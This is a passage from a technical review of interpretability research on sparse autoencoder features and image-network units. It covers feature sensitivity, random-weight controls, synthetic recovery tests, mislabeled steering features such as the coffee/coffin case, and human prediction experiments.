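Templeton and colleagues had trouble measuring this and made only a basic check. They showed Claude 3 Sonnet the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the bridge feature fired strongly on every version.

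Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) found a way to measure sensitivity for thousands of features in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*:

1. Collect 15 texts that activate the feature. Ten are its strongest and five come from the rest, with stronger ones more likely.
2. Give them to a language model and ask for ten new texts of the same kind.
3. Run the new texts through the original model. The sensitivity is the fraction that activate the feature.

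They deliberately left any description of the feature out of the request. When they added an automatic description in early tests, the new texts activated the feature less often. They think this was because the descriptions were sometimes too general.

In an SAE with about a million features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, most of the tested features had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 features that seemed well understood, with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 (2%) fired on a fifth or fewer.

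Tian and colleagues tested whether some texts failed to activate a feature because the language model had written them poorly. They asked people to compare new texts with the feature's real examples, without telling them where the texts came from. People judged 79% of the texts that had failed to activate the feature to be indistinguishable from its examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. So in most of the failed cases, people couldn't see a difference that evidently affected whether the feature activated.

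The true rate of insensitive features may be higher. Tian and colleagues excluded features that had fewer than 15 activating texts in 2 million tokens or that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples. These two filters removed 79% of the features from SAEs of this size. The remaining features were relatively common and simple, but a safety researcher may be looking for rare ones.

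Larger dictionaries had lower sensitivity, averaging between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption. If a dictionary has features for both "math" and "algebra", training for sparsity makes the "math" feature less likely to activate on algebra, because the "algebra" feature already covers it. Larger dictionaries contain more narrow features, so absorption could explain some of the decline, although Tian and colleagues did not test this.

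Because of absorption, examples missing from one feature's list may be on a neighboring feature's list. We can't spot insensitive features by how close their nearest neighbor is, because the correlation between a feature's sensitivity and its cosine with the nearest decoder vector was only 0.06.

### Better ways to choose examples

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. A separate list of top-activating examples for each dataset is better than one pooled list, for the reason given earlier. If the lists agree, that is good evidence that the interpretation isn't an accident of one corpus. If they disagree, the feature may be specialized or may have several meanings, and more tests are needed to find out which.

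An easier check is to repeat the procedure on the same corpus with several random draws of examples, which Van der Ben and colleagues suggest doing routinely. They advise caution if the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is below 0.5, or if the overlap in best-scoring features between draws is less than twice what chance would predict. This check detects unstable scores but misses any meaning that appears in none of the draws.

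To cover weak activations, researchers can sample examples at every level of strength. Golimblevskaia and colleagues sort a feature's activations into 20 bins by strength and draw 100 examples. If a bin contains n activations, each of them gets the weight

w = 1 / n^0.9

so the whole bin has a weight of n × n^(−0.9) = n^0.1. A bin with 10,000 weak activations is then only about twice as likely to supply the next example as a bin with 10 strong ones, instead of 1,000 times as likely. This sampling has a cost. Reviewing earlier experiments, van der Ben and colleagues report that descriptions written from only the top examples are specific but miss much of a feature's behavior, while examples from all levels can lead to descriptions that are too broad. Neither choice is best for every purpose.

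The scoring step can catch descriptions that are too broad if some of the negative examples, the texts that don't activate the feature, closely resemble the ones that do. Suppose a feature fires on baseball statistics and a model describes it as "sports". If the negative examples are random, few will be about sports, so the description will separate the two groups almost perfectly. If they include football reports and interviews with baseball players, the description won't separate them as well. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) search for sentences that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. They report that such sentences falsify explanations more effectively and expose biases in existing methods. They also got better explanations by building each one from several components and refining it step by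 step.

When a feature has several meanings, it helps to separate its examples before describing them. Grouping them by topic may put together texts that activate the feature for different reasons, so Golimblevskaia and colleagues group them by cause. They work with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but approximate a layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activations. For each example, they record the earlier features and attention heads that contributed to the activation. They cluster the examples by the Jaccard similarity of these sets, describe each cluster separately and then combine the descriptions. They say that this reveals patterns that activations alone miss.

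The same group can describe some features without a dataset. They compare the feature's encoder vector with the embeddings of all the tokens in the vocabulary, keep the tokens that stand out, and add candidates from strongly connected features in earlier layers. This is a nearest-vector explanation, but they also run each candidate through the model and discard it if the feature doesn't fire. For features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context, the descriptions are as good as or better than those from standard methods, but features that depend on context still need examples.

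### Generating examples instead of finding them

A more radical remedy is to generate the examples instead of drawing them from a dataset. Feature visualization has long done this for images, but optimizing an image only for activation often produces one that doesn't resemble anything in the real world.

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), describes a compromise. Let p(x) be the probability of an image x in the natural world and s(x) the feature's activation on it. Keeping only images above a cutoff m amounts to sampling from

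q(x) = p(x) / P(s > m) if s(x) > m, and 0 otherwise

Strong activations are rare, so many of the images that pass will only just pass, and a small change in the cutoff can replace many of them. The alternative is to make every image more likely in proportion to an exponential of its activation:

q(x) = p(x) e^(βs(x)) / Z

where β sets how much activation counts and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. They prove that, for the same average activation, this distribution stays at least as close to natural images as the cutoff does. In simulated two-dimensional data, a small change in the target activation altered the cutoff version up to about twice as much as the smooth one. To sample real images this way, they guide an image generator with the feature's activation.

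For language models, the most developed system is from November 2026. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*. They took a copy of Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, and trained it to receive a direction as input and write a text that activates it. First the copy learned from pairs of directions and existing texts. Then they used reinforcement learning, with a reward equal to the highest cosine between the direction and the original model's vectors on the generated text:

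s(v, x) = max over tokens t of cos(v, h_t(x))

Anyone can check the result by running the text through the original model, without needing a person or another language model to judge it.

The system generated eight texts for each of 512 SAE features that it had not seen in training. For 89% of the features, at least one text activated the feature. For 31%, the best text had a higher activation than anything in a corpus of 10 million tokens, so the corpus's top-activating example was not the strongest possible input. The 31% figure depends on the size of the corpus, and the top example from billions of tokens would be harder to beat.

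Generated texts also worked better for identifying directions that rarely occur in pure form in ordinary text. De Schamphelaere and colleagues made steering vectors for 334 known concepts and asked a language model to pick the right concept out of ten, given eight texts. It was right 96% of the time with generated texts and 61% with texts from the corpus.

Generated examples aren't limited to what a corpus contains, but they led to worse descriptions of SAE features. Given a description based on generated texts, a scoring model recognized only 38% of the new corpus texts that activated the feature, compared with 71% for a description based on corpus texts. The descriptions from generated texts were accurate but too narrow. The generator is rewarded for the strongest activation, so it tends to write the same kind of text repeatedly, which worsens the bias toward extreme cases. Choosing the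 most varied of its texts didn't close the gap. The generator also failed more often on features that depend on position. It could not activate 29% of the features for lists and tables, compared with 0.1% of those for topics.

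## Experiments with random networks, known features and steering

A sensible list of neighbors may reflect the data more than anything the network learned. Recipes share words with other recipes, so even an untrained network may place them close together. To rule this out, researchers need to apply the same method to an untrained network as a control and check whether the explanations get worse. They can also build artificial data from known features, or change a feature inside a running model and see whether the effect fits the feature's label.

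### Networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran such a control in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on the residual stream of each trained model and of four altered versions:

- all weights, including the token embeddings, replaced by random numbers with the same mean and variance
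- the same, but with the original embeddings kept
- the model as it was before its first training step
- the trained model, with fresh random noise in place of a token's embedding every time the token occurs

The noise version checks the test itself. A word no longer has a consistent vector there, so descriptions based on the text should fail.

For 100 features per SAE, a language model wrote a description of each feature from examples that activate it, then scored the description by fuzzing, the test on marked tokens. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomized networks overlapped, while the noise version scored near chance. The scores for trained and randomized networks differed more in the smallest models, which fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

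A random network can produce features worth describing because it still gives the same word a similar vector each time. An SAE can learn a feature for the vectors of "whale", for example, and the description "the word *whale*" will predict very well when that feature activates. The description is correct, but it reflects the text and nothing that training added.

Heap and colleagues looked for this with a measure of how widely a feature's activation spreads over different tokens. If p_t is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t in its top examples, the entropy is

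H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

A feature that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose from early to later layers in the trained models but stayed low in the random networks. Training had therefore changed the features, but the average description score couldn't show it, because a feature for one word is at least as easy to describe as an abstract one.

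The study didn't compare lists of nearest vectors. For top-activating examples, its results give more reason to doubt a list in which the same word activates the feature every time than one in which different words express the same idea. The result may also be specific to language. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess, where SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones.

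### Recovering features that are known in advance

With a real language model, nobody has a list of the true features to check an SAE against. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore made artificial data for *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They drew 3,200 random directions w_i in a space of 100 dimensions and built each vector as

x = b_1 c_1 w_1 + b_2 c_2 w_2 + … + b_3200 c_3200 w_3200

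where b_i is 1 if feature i is present and 0 otherwise, and c_i is its strength. About 20 features were present at a time. The SAEs had every advantage: a dictionary of exactly 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active ones.

The researchers measured recovery as the highest cosine between each true direction and any decoder vector. The formula for random directions, √(2 ln m / d), gives a nearest match of about 0.4 by chance here, so a match above 0.8 is far beyond chance.

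They compared four SAE designs. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest activations on each input, BatchTopK keeps the largest across a batch of inputs, JumpReLU learns activation thresholds, and Matryoshka arranges its features in a hierarchy. When all the true features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 of 3,200, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka also recovered almost none, although these three designs explained about 67% of the variance in the data.

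In a more realistic setting, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features, and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

Part of the reason is simple arithmetic. The frequencies were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10^−5.5 to 10^−1.2, a range of 4.3 powers of ten. The most common 8% of features therefore account for

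1 − 10^(−0.08 × 4.3) ≈ 55%

of all occurrences. An SAE that learns those features and approximates the rest can reconstruct most of the data while missing over 90% of the dictionary. Frequency can't be the whole explanation, though, because three designs also failed when all features were equally common. With 20 active entries to describe a vector of only 100 numbers, many wrong dictionaries give a decent reconstruction.

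When an SAE has missed a rare concept, the decoder vector nearest to the concept's true direction represents something else, and nothing in a list of neighbors shows that the concept is missing. The experiment doesn't show whether SAEs preserve the relations between the features they do find, because the true directions were random and the relations between neighbors had no meaning.

These features were also independent, whereas real concepts tend to occur together. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on a benchmark with correlated features. With 20 active entries, the average cosine between true and learned features was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the other designs.

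### Dictionaries with random parts

For real activations, the same researchers made SAEs that could learn only in part. They trained them on several layers of two language models. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, for example, each dictionary had 73,728 features. They compared the ordinary SAE with three restricted versions:

- Frozen Decoder: the decoder vectors stay at their random starting values.
- Soft-Frozen Decoder: each decoder vector may move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.
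- Frozen Encoder: the encoder vectors stay random, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

The detection test for interpretability used 50 texts that activate a feature and 50 that don't, so guessing would score 0.5. The ordinary BatchTopK SAE scored 0.90 and its Soft-Frozen version 0.88. The paper's abstract gives 0.87 for the baselines, without naming the version. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

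The table shows three other measures for BatchTopK SAEs. "Probing" measures how accurately the single best feature identifies a concept such as positive sentiment. "Editing" measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject without altering others, for instance changing Paris's country to Japan while keeping its language as French.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
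|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the restricted versions "match" ordinary SAEs, but this takes the best restricted version for each measure, and no single version matches on all of them. Across all their layers and models, the ordinary SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Learning usually helped, so the safer conclusion is that an SAE can get most of the way to a good score without it.

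The Soft-Frozen version is also a weaker control than its name suggests. A vector of length 1 that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its random start r can be written as

d = 0.8 r + 0.6 u

where u is perpendicular to r and free to learn. If u points along a concept's direction, d has a cosine of 0.6 with that concept, about 29 standard deviations above chance in this space. The researchers calculate that a random start has practically no chance of lying within a cosine of 0.8 of a given concept. That is true, but a feature doesn't have to be so close to its concept to be informative.

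Neighbor lists could survive this restriction too. If two vectors of this kind have unrelated random parts, their cosine is roughly 0.36 times the cosine of their learned parts, plus noise of about 0.02. A learned similarity of 0.5 would appear as about 0.18, which is still well above the noise.

The Frozen Decoder is more informative about nearest vectors. When its directions are drawn uniformly at random from the whole space, its neighbor lists are meaningless by construction, and the highest of 73,728 cosines would be about 0.1. The best single feature in that version still identified concepts with an accuracy of 0.67, compared with 0.72 for the ordinary SAE. The encoder had learned when each feature should fire, so a feature could have sensible top-activating examples even though its decoder neighbors were random. Good scores for individual features are therefore no evidence that the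 same dictionary's neighbor lists are meaningful.

With the Frozen Encoder, by contrast, chance largely determines which inputs activate a feature, yet some features still get accurate descriptions. Bolukbasi and colleagues had found the same with random directions in BERT.

None of this shows that the neighbor lists of an ordinary SAE are meaningless. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs. They also report that TopK's advantage on artificial data disappeared on real activations, where its restricted versions again did nearly as well. They infer that the artificial setup produced the advantage. But if these measures can't detect whether an SAE has found the true features, they also can't show that TopK failed to find them.

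### A matching decoder vector that never fires

The Frozen Decoder deliberately separates the encoder from the decoder, but Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found that the two can also diverge in ordinary training. Bal trained a toy model to compress 32 known features into 8 dimensions. The model dropped the 10 least important features and represented the other 22 well. Bal then trained SAEs with 128 entries on the compressed vectors and, for each of the 22 feature directions, found the decoder vector with the highest absolute cosine similarity. A direction counted as recovered if this similarity was at least 0.90.

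The next step was to present inputs containing only one true feature, and to see whether the matching SAE feature fired and what happened when it was removed. The specificity of the removal is

specificity = drop in the matching output / average change in the other outputs

In a well-trained SAE, all 22 features passed the cosine test, but two of the matches never fired on any of 500 inputs that contained the true feature. Their cosines were 0.9997 and 0.9998. In a deliberately poor SAE, 18 features passed and three of the matches never fired. (The paper's headline figure of 77% comes from an earlier run of the poor SAE. It counts the best match for every feature, and only one of the 17 silent matches in that run had passed the cosine test.)

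All five silent matches in the two SAEs came from pairs of properties that the model stored in superposition as opposite directions (h = f_1 − f_2). If an SAE learns one feature for such a pair, with encoder and decoder weights both equal to 1, the feature's activation is ReLU(h), which is 1 when only the first property is present and 0 when only the second is. The decoder matches both properties perfectly if signs are ignored, but the feature activates only for the first.

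Keeping the sign of the cosine solves this problem. The two near-perfect matches in the good SAE would then have cosines close to −1, so they would come last in an ordinary neighbor list. But a feature whose decoder vector matches the true direction, sign included, can still fail to fire on it. Suppose a TopK SAE keeps only the largest activation, and the true direction is w. Feature A has w as its decoder vector, but its encoder gives w a value of 0.8. Feature B has a less accurate decoder vector, but its encoder gives w a value of 0.9, so only B fires. In the poor SAE, one match with a cosine of 0.924 was so close to the TopK cutoff that rounding differences between Windows and Linux determined whether it counted as a silent match.

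Cosine similarity partly predicted causal effects. Across both SAEs in the earlier run, its correlation with the logarithm of specificity was 0.657, accounting for about 43% of the variation. In the later run, among matches that fired, the correlation was 0.859 in the good SAE and 0.471 in the poor one, or 74% and 22% of the variation. Cosine is therefore less informative when the SAE is poor, and it is hard to know how good an SAE is on a real model. The samples are small, with 21 and 18 matches from one training run each.

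The silent features could still steer the output. When Bal forced one on with the correct sign, the matching output rose 143 to 310 times as much as the others changed on average. A decoder vector may therefore correctly predict the effect of adding it even when the feature is useless as a detector. Researchers need to test the encoder if they want to monitor a concept, or the decoder if they want to steer with it.

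Bal also tested 83 concepts on a public SAE for GPT-2 Small, estimating each concept's direction from eight prompts about it and eight others. Only seven concepts had a direction with a cosine of 0.5 or more to any decoder vector, and one of the seven matching features never fired on its concept. One decoder vector was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. It behaves like a hub, but directions estimated from so few prompts may also share errors that pull them toward the same vector.

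### Neighbors that share a file format

Some image classifiers use neighbors to make the decision itself. A prototype network compares patches of a new image with prototypes, which are stored patches from its training images, and picks a class from the similarities. If z is the vector for a patch and p the vector for a prototype, the similarity is

s(z, p) = log((‖z − p‖ + 1) / (‖z − p‖ + ε))

where ε is a small positive number, so that similarity rises as the distance falls. The network can then justify its answer by displaying the two patches side by side: this wing looks like that wing.

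In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested whether the patches are similar for the reason a viewer would assume. They randomly chose half of the species in a collection of bird photographs and saved the images of those species as JPEGs at 20% quality, which leaves marks that people barely notice. They then trained three prototype networks on the mixed collection and compared how each one handled a compressed test image and its original.

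On compressed images, the networks computed strong similarities between plausible parts of birds. In the researchers' examples, these similarities dropped sharply for the original images, though the two versions look alike to a person. The order of the prototypes also changed, so the explanation of the network's answer would have used different neighbors.

The compression marks also affected the networks' decisions. The three networks correctly classified 80% to 82% of test images when the same species were compressed as in training, but only 45% to 50% when none were. Half of the species were never compressed, so if accuracy on those stayed at around 80%, accuracy on the other half must have fallen to between 9% and 18%.

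The patches really were close in representation space, and this closeness helped with the task the researchers had set. But the viewer guessed its cause wrong, because a pair of patches doesn't show whether the plumage or the file format made them close. Compressing a random half of all training images largely removed the accuracy gap between compressed images (75% to 77%) and originals (76% to 78%). The similarities became less erratic but still changed somewhat.

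The dataset's flaw was deliberate, but datasets assembled from several hospitals or cameras can have the same flaw by accident. The experiment also suggests a way to check any neighborhood explanation based on inputs, which is to change a property that shouldn't matter and see whether the neighbors change.

### Coffee, coffins and caskets

A feature's neighbors and examples might still predict its effects, even if the reason for the resemblance is unclear. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt tested this in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), using the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open model. They used public SAEs for the model's 32 layers, with about 32,000 features per layer. An automated pipeline had already labeled the features based on the examples that activated them.

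Some labels worked well. A layer-18 feature labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. The model normally completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but turning up this feature changed the drink to coffee. Turning up a more abstract feature, for regret and mourning, made the model write sad stories from cheerful prompts.

Another feature, in layer 29, was labeled "references to coffee" but responded to the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues turned it down and gave the model a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature labeled "Morocco" likewise fired on "morsel" and "morals". In ordinary text, "coff" nearly always belongs to "coffee", so a list of the coffee feature's top examples could easily contain only that word.

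They also tested whether labels distinguish similar features. Layer 18 alone had five features with labels about coffee, including one for café culture and one for coffee's cultural significance. For each feature, they chose ten terms that fit its label better than the other four labels. The feature with the matching label responded most strongly in only two of the five sets. One of the five features, labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", fired after "cup of" and "drank", even in "cup of poison", but not on the word "coffee" by itself. All five would look closely related on a list of labels, and a researcher couldn't tell from the list which one to steer with.

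Steering sometimes led to a related concept instead of the one on the label:

| Label of the feature | Prompt | Normal output | Output when steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | "My favorite sport is" | Baseball | Soccer at strength 1, tennis at 2 |
| Effects of coffee on health | "My favorite drink is" | Margarita | Coffee at strength 5, hot tea first at 6 and 8 |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | "An example for a bird is" | Hummingbird | American robin at strengths 2, 5 and 10 |

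The prompts already limited the answer to a sport, a drink or a bird, so these results don't show that a label predicts the general area of an effect, even if it misses the exact concept. The published comparisons also show only one continuation per setting, and a small push in any direction might have changed baseball to soccer. Steering with random directions would have shown how often that happens.

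Ronge and colleagues present their cases as examples and don't estimate how common such failures are. They argue that failures this easy to find are unacceptable in a safety tool. They also argue that researchers should first test features by their effects, because they found no way to tell from a label whether its feature would behave as described.

### Steering with a feature's neighbors

Steering with a feature's neighbors is a stronger test of whether neighbors share effects. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, start from the usual way of steering a model toward a goal such as less toxic text. A researcher compares each feature's activations on good and bad examples, ranks the features by the difference, and adds the top k to the model's activations. This method can miss part of a concept that is split among several features,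 because some of those features may rank too low to be chosen.

Their method fills part of the list with neighbors:

1. Rank the features as usual, and keep a pool larger than k.
2. Take the highest-ranked feature as a core feature.
3. Add the features in the pool whose decoder vectors have the highest cosine with it.
4. Repeat with the next core feature until there are k features in total.
5. Multiply each neighbor's strength by its highest cosine with any core feature.

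They tried this with four ranking methods on two models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-2B, and three tasks: reducing toxicity, changing sentiment, and controlling behavior when sources of knowledge conflict. Success rates rose in all 24 combinations, by an average of 1.4 percentage points. The largest gain was 4.5 points, from 80.8% to 85.3%, for toxicity in Llama-2-7B, and the smallest was 0.02 points. At a lenient threshold of p < 0.1, 17 of the 24 gains were statistically significant. On the larger Gemma3-12B, 11 of 12 combinations improved.

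The controls are the best evidence that the neighbors themselves contributed. On the toxicity task in Gemma-2-2B, Liu and colleagues replaced the neighbors with random features from the same pool, left them out, or used ten times as many top-ranked features.

| Ranking method | Usual top k | Core features only | Core plus random | Ten times as many | Core plus neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
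| Diffmean | 68.6% | 65.6% | 67.0% | 66.2% | 70.2% |
| SAIF | 66.5% | 64.6% | 65.6% | 64.8% | 67.7% |
| STA | 69.1% | 64.1% | 64.1% | 65.8% | 70.1% |
| SpARE | 70.4% | 68.6% | 69.1% | 69.1% | 71.6% |

Neighbors beat random features by 2 to 6 points, so decoder cosine carries some information about effects. But part of the gain may come simply from a stronger push along the core features. A neighbor with a cosine of 0.5 to a core feature also pushes the model along that feature at half strength, while a random feature hardly does. There was no control with stronger steering along the core features alone, which would show whether the neighbors add anything else.

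The labels of the neighbors are much less reassuring, because two odd neighbors were closer than a sensible one. A feature for differing perspectives in relationships had a neighbor for technical errors in programming at a cosine of 0.44, and a feature for medical test results had a neighbor for punctuation marks, also at 0.44. The core feature for strong frustration or anger had a more sensible neighbor, for profanity and strong negative emotions, but at a cosine of only 0.20.

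Liu and colleagues calculate that chance is very unlikely to produce a cosine above 0.24 in this SAE, and the average neighbor's cosine was higher. Their threshold is strict because it has to hold for all pairs at once. For a single feature among about 65,000 random directions, the nearest neighbor would have a cosine of about 0.10, so 0.20 is still well above what chance would produce. The odd pairs are harder to explain, but their automated labels may be wrong, or the features may share an effect that the labels don't mention. Either way, a high cosine didn't guarantee a neighbor whose label helps a reader understand the feature.

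The method also searches for neighbors only among features that already differ between good and bad examples. Its success shows that similarity is useful as a second filter after a statistical one, but a feature's nearest neighbors in the whole dictionary might not steer the same way.

### Explanations built from interventions

If examples and neighbors don't reliably predict a feature's effects, one could explain the feature from the effects themselves. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) do this for image features in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*. They give a vision-language model a blank white image, add one SAE feature's decoder vector to the activations of its image encoder, and ask the model what it sees. They use the answer as the feature's description, with no dataset involved.

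A description's score is the probability that a picture made from it by an image generator activates the feature more than a random photograph does, so chance level is 0.5. The comparison used the top five images for each feature, with a heatmap of where the feature was active.

| Description based on | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering on a blank image | 0.675 | 0.655 |
| Top-activating images | 0.791 | 0.775 |
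| Both together | 0.838 | 0.833 |

Steering alone did worse than examples alone, but combining them did best. The two methods seem to make different mistakes. In one case, the top images led to the description "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering led to a description of a dense cluster of branches with small, dark berries. The feature evidently responded to the branches in the photographs rather than the birds.

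To see how often this happens, Ferrando and colleagues examined 300 features on which the two methods differed most. With heatmaps, descriptions based on the top images named an animal instead of the background for 125 of the InternVL3 features, or 42%. When the researchers hid the parts of each image where the feature was inactive, this fell to 19, or 6%. These rates don't apply to features in general, because the 300 were selected for disagreement. Hiding the inactive parts can help, but heatmaps scored about as well or better overall.

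The more similar a feature's description from steering was to its description from top images, the better the top-image description tended to score. A researcher could therefore use steering to decide which example-based descriptions to trust, even without using the steering descriptions themselves.

Another system displays the effect as a picture. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, change one SAE feature in the vectors for an image's patches and reconstruct the image from the result. If z is the feature's activation on a patch, w its decoder vector and γ the chosen multiplier, the patch's vector h becomes

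h′ = h + (γ − 1) z w

Setting γ = 1 changes nothing, while setting γ = 0 removes the feature's contribution. Comparing the reconstructions can distinguish properties that occur in the same places, such as whether a pattern of markings is present and how dense it is.

They tested how much this helps a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, predict activations. For each feature, it saw two new images that the network represents as similar overall but that differ strongly in the feature's activation, and had to pick the one with the higher activation. Guessing would be right half the time. These are the results for the image encoder DINOv3:

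| Evidence shown | North American birds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written description only | 62.8% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Top examples | 66.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Top examples and interventions | 68.2% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| Top and low-activation examples | 73.0% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds of evidence | 74.8% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

The written description, which the same model wrote from the top examples, was less useful than the examples. On three datasets of closely related categories (two of birds and one of cars), and with two image encoders, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, adding interventions to the top examples raised accuracy by 1.5 points on average. Adding images with low activations raised it by 6 points. On the more varied ImageNet photographs, interventions lowered accuracy with DINOv3 and raised it slightly with SigLIP 2.

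This test favors examples because it measures when a feature is active rather than what the feature does. Even so, the easiest improvement was to show images on which the feature is inactive.

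## Whether people can predict a network from examples

If a unit's top-activating examples explain it, a person who studies them should be able to predict the unit's response to a new image. Researchers test this with a forward-prediction task, much like the one Gu and colleagues gave to a language model. It is a harder test than asking whether the examples share a pattern, since annotators in the BERT study saw patterns even for random directions.

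### Choosing between two new images

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports the first such experiment on units inside a network rather than on its final answers. The experiment used GoogLeNet, a 2014 image classifier. Each unit is a channel, which applies the same detector at every position in an image, and its activation is the detector's average response across those positions.

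On each trial, a participant saw nine images that activate the unit strongly on one side of the screen and nine that activate it weakly on the other. Two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range, appeared between them. The participant picked the one they thought would activate the unit more, rated their confidence and then learned the answer. Guessing would be right half the time.

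Ten people who already knew about such networks did this for 45 units. They were right 92% of the time (±2 points, or two standard errors) when the examples were natural photographs, 82% of the time (±4) when the examples were synthetic images (feature visualizations), and close to chance with no examples. They also answered almost four seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images.

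This is the best evidence in favor of top-activating examples. Accuracy was only slightly higher on the nine units the researchers had picked for being easy to interpret than on the 36 they chose at random. In a second experiment with 23 people, those who knew nothing about neural networks did about as well as those who knew something about them.

The design favored participants, and Borowski and colleagues describe the result as an upper bound. The two new photographs came from near the extremes of a set of 50,000, with the strongly activating one ranked between 91st and 110th and the weakly activating one among the 20 lowest. In the second experiment, accuracy was 91% when participants saw nine strongly and nine weakly activating photographs, but only 73% when they saw a single strongly activating one. Several participants said they relied on the weakly activating images to rule out one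 of the two choices. The language model in Gu and colleagues' study also benefited from images with low activations.

People's impressions of a display were a poor guide to its usefulness. Participants' ratings of how intuitive the synthetic images were varied widely and averaged out to neutral, but with those images they were right 82% of the time. This is a reason to be cautious about studies that only collect ratings. For example, Zhou and colleagues had four people and two language models rate the clarity of images generated for 100 SAE features on a scale from 1 to 4. Their method of guiding an image generator got the highest ratings, but we don't know whether anyone could use the images to predict when a feature would activate.

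### Which part of the image matters

A person can choose the right photograph without knowing what in it activates the unit. For example, if a unit's strongest examples are all dogs and its weakest are all landscapes, a person can answer correctly by choosing the dog, whether the unit responds to eyes, fur or a whole face.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task that does depend on the difference:

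1. Take a photograph that activates the unit strongly.
2. Make two copies, and cover part of each with a plain square 90 pixels wide. In one copy, the square goes where it lowers the activation most, and in the other where it lowers it least.
3. Ask which copy still activates the unit more.

They recruited 323 people online and used answers from 50 people for each type of display. Besides photographs and synthetic images, they tested a mixture of the two, and photographs blurred everywhere except in the patch that most affected the unit's activation.

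| Examples shown | Two new photographs | Two covered copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | close to 50% | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 82% | 67% |
| Natural photographs | 92% | 66–67% |
| Mixed or blurred | not tested | 66–67% |

A survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), defines the utility of an explanation as

P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

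By this measure, the photographs raised accuracy by about 40 percentage points in the first task and 6 or 7 in the second. Even the second gain may overstate what people learned about the unit, because always choosing the copy whose main object is less covered gives an accuracy of 63% without any examples. Accuracy with the displays was about four points higher than that.

Inattention doesn't explain the low scores, since two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher. More surprisingly, the blurred photographs helped no more than the ordinary ones, even though they marked the important patch.

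However, the two tasks differ in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole drop to a lack of causal knowledge. Two copies of one photograph often have more similar activations than two photographs from opposite ends of the range, and people tended to do better when the copies' activations differed more. The second task also showed no weakly activating examples. A square of fixed size may cover only part of what the unit responds to, or may also cover much that it doesn't respond to.

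There is separate evidence that the first task can be solved by resemblance alone. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that only measures how similar two images look. Let q⁺ and q⁻ be the new images with high and low activation, E⁺ and E⁻ the two sets of examples, and s(q, E) the average similarity between an image and a set. The program's probability of choosing correctly is

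p = σ(α [(s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)) − (s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻))])

where σ converts any number into a probability and α sets how confident the program is. In words, the program does well if q⁺ looks more like the strong examples than q⁻ does, relative to the weak ones.

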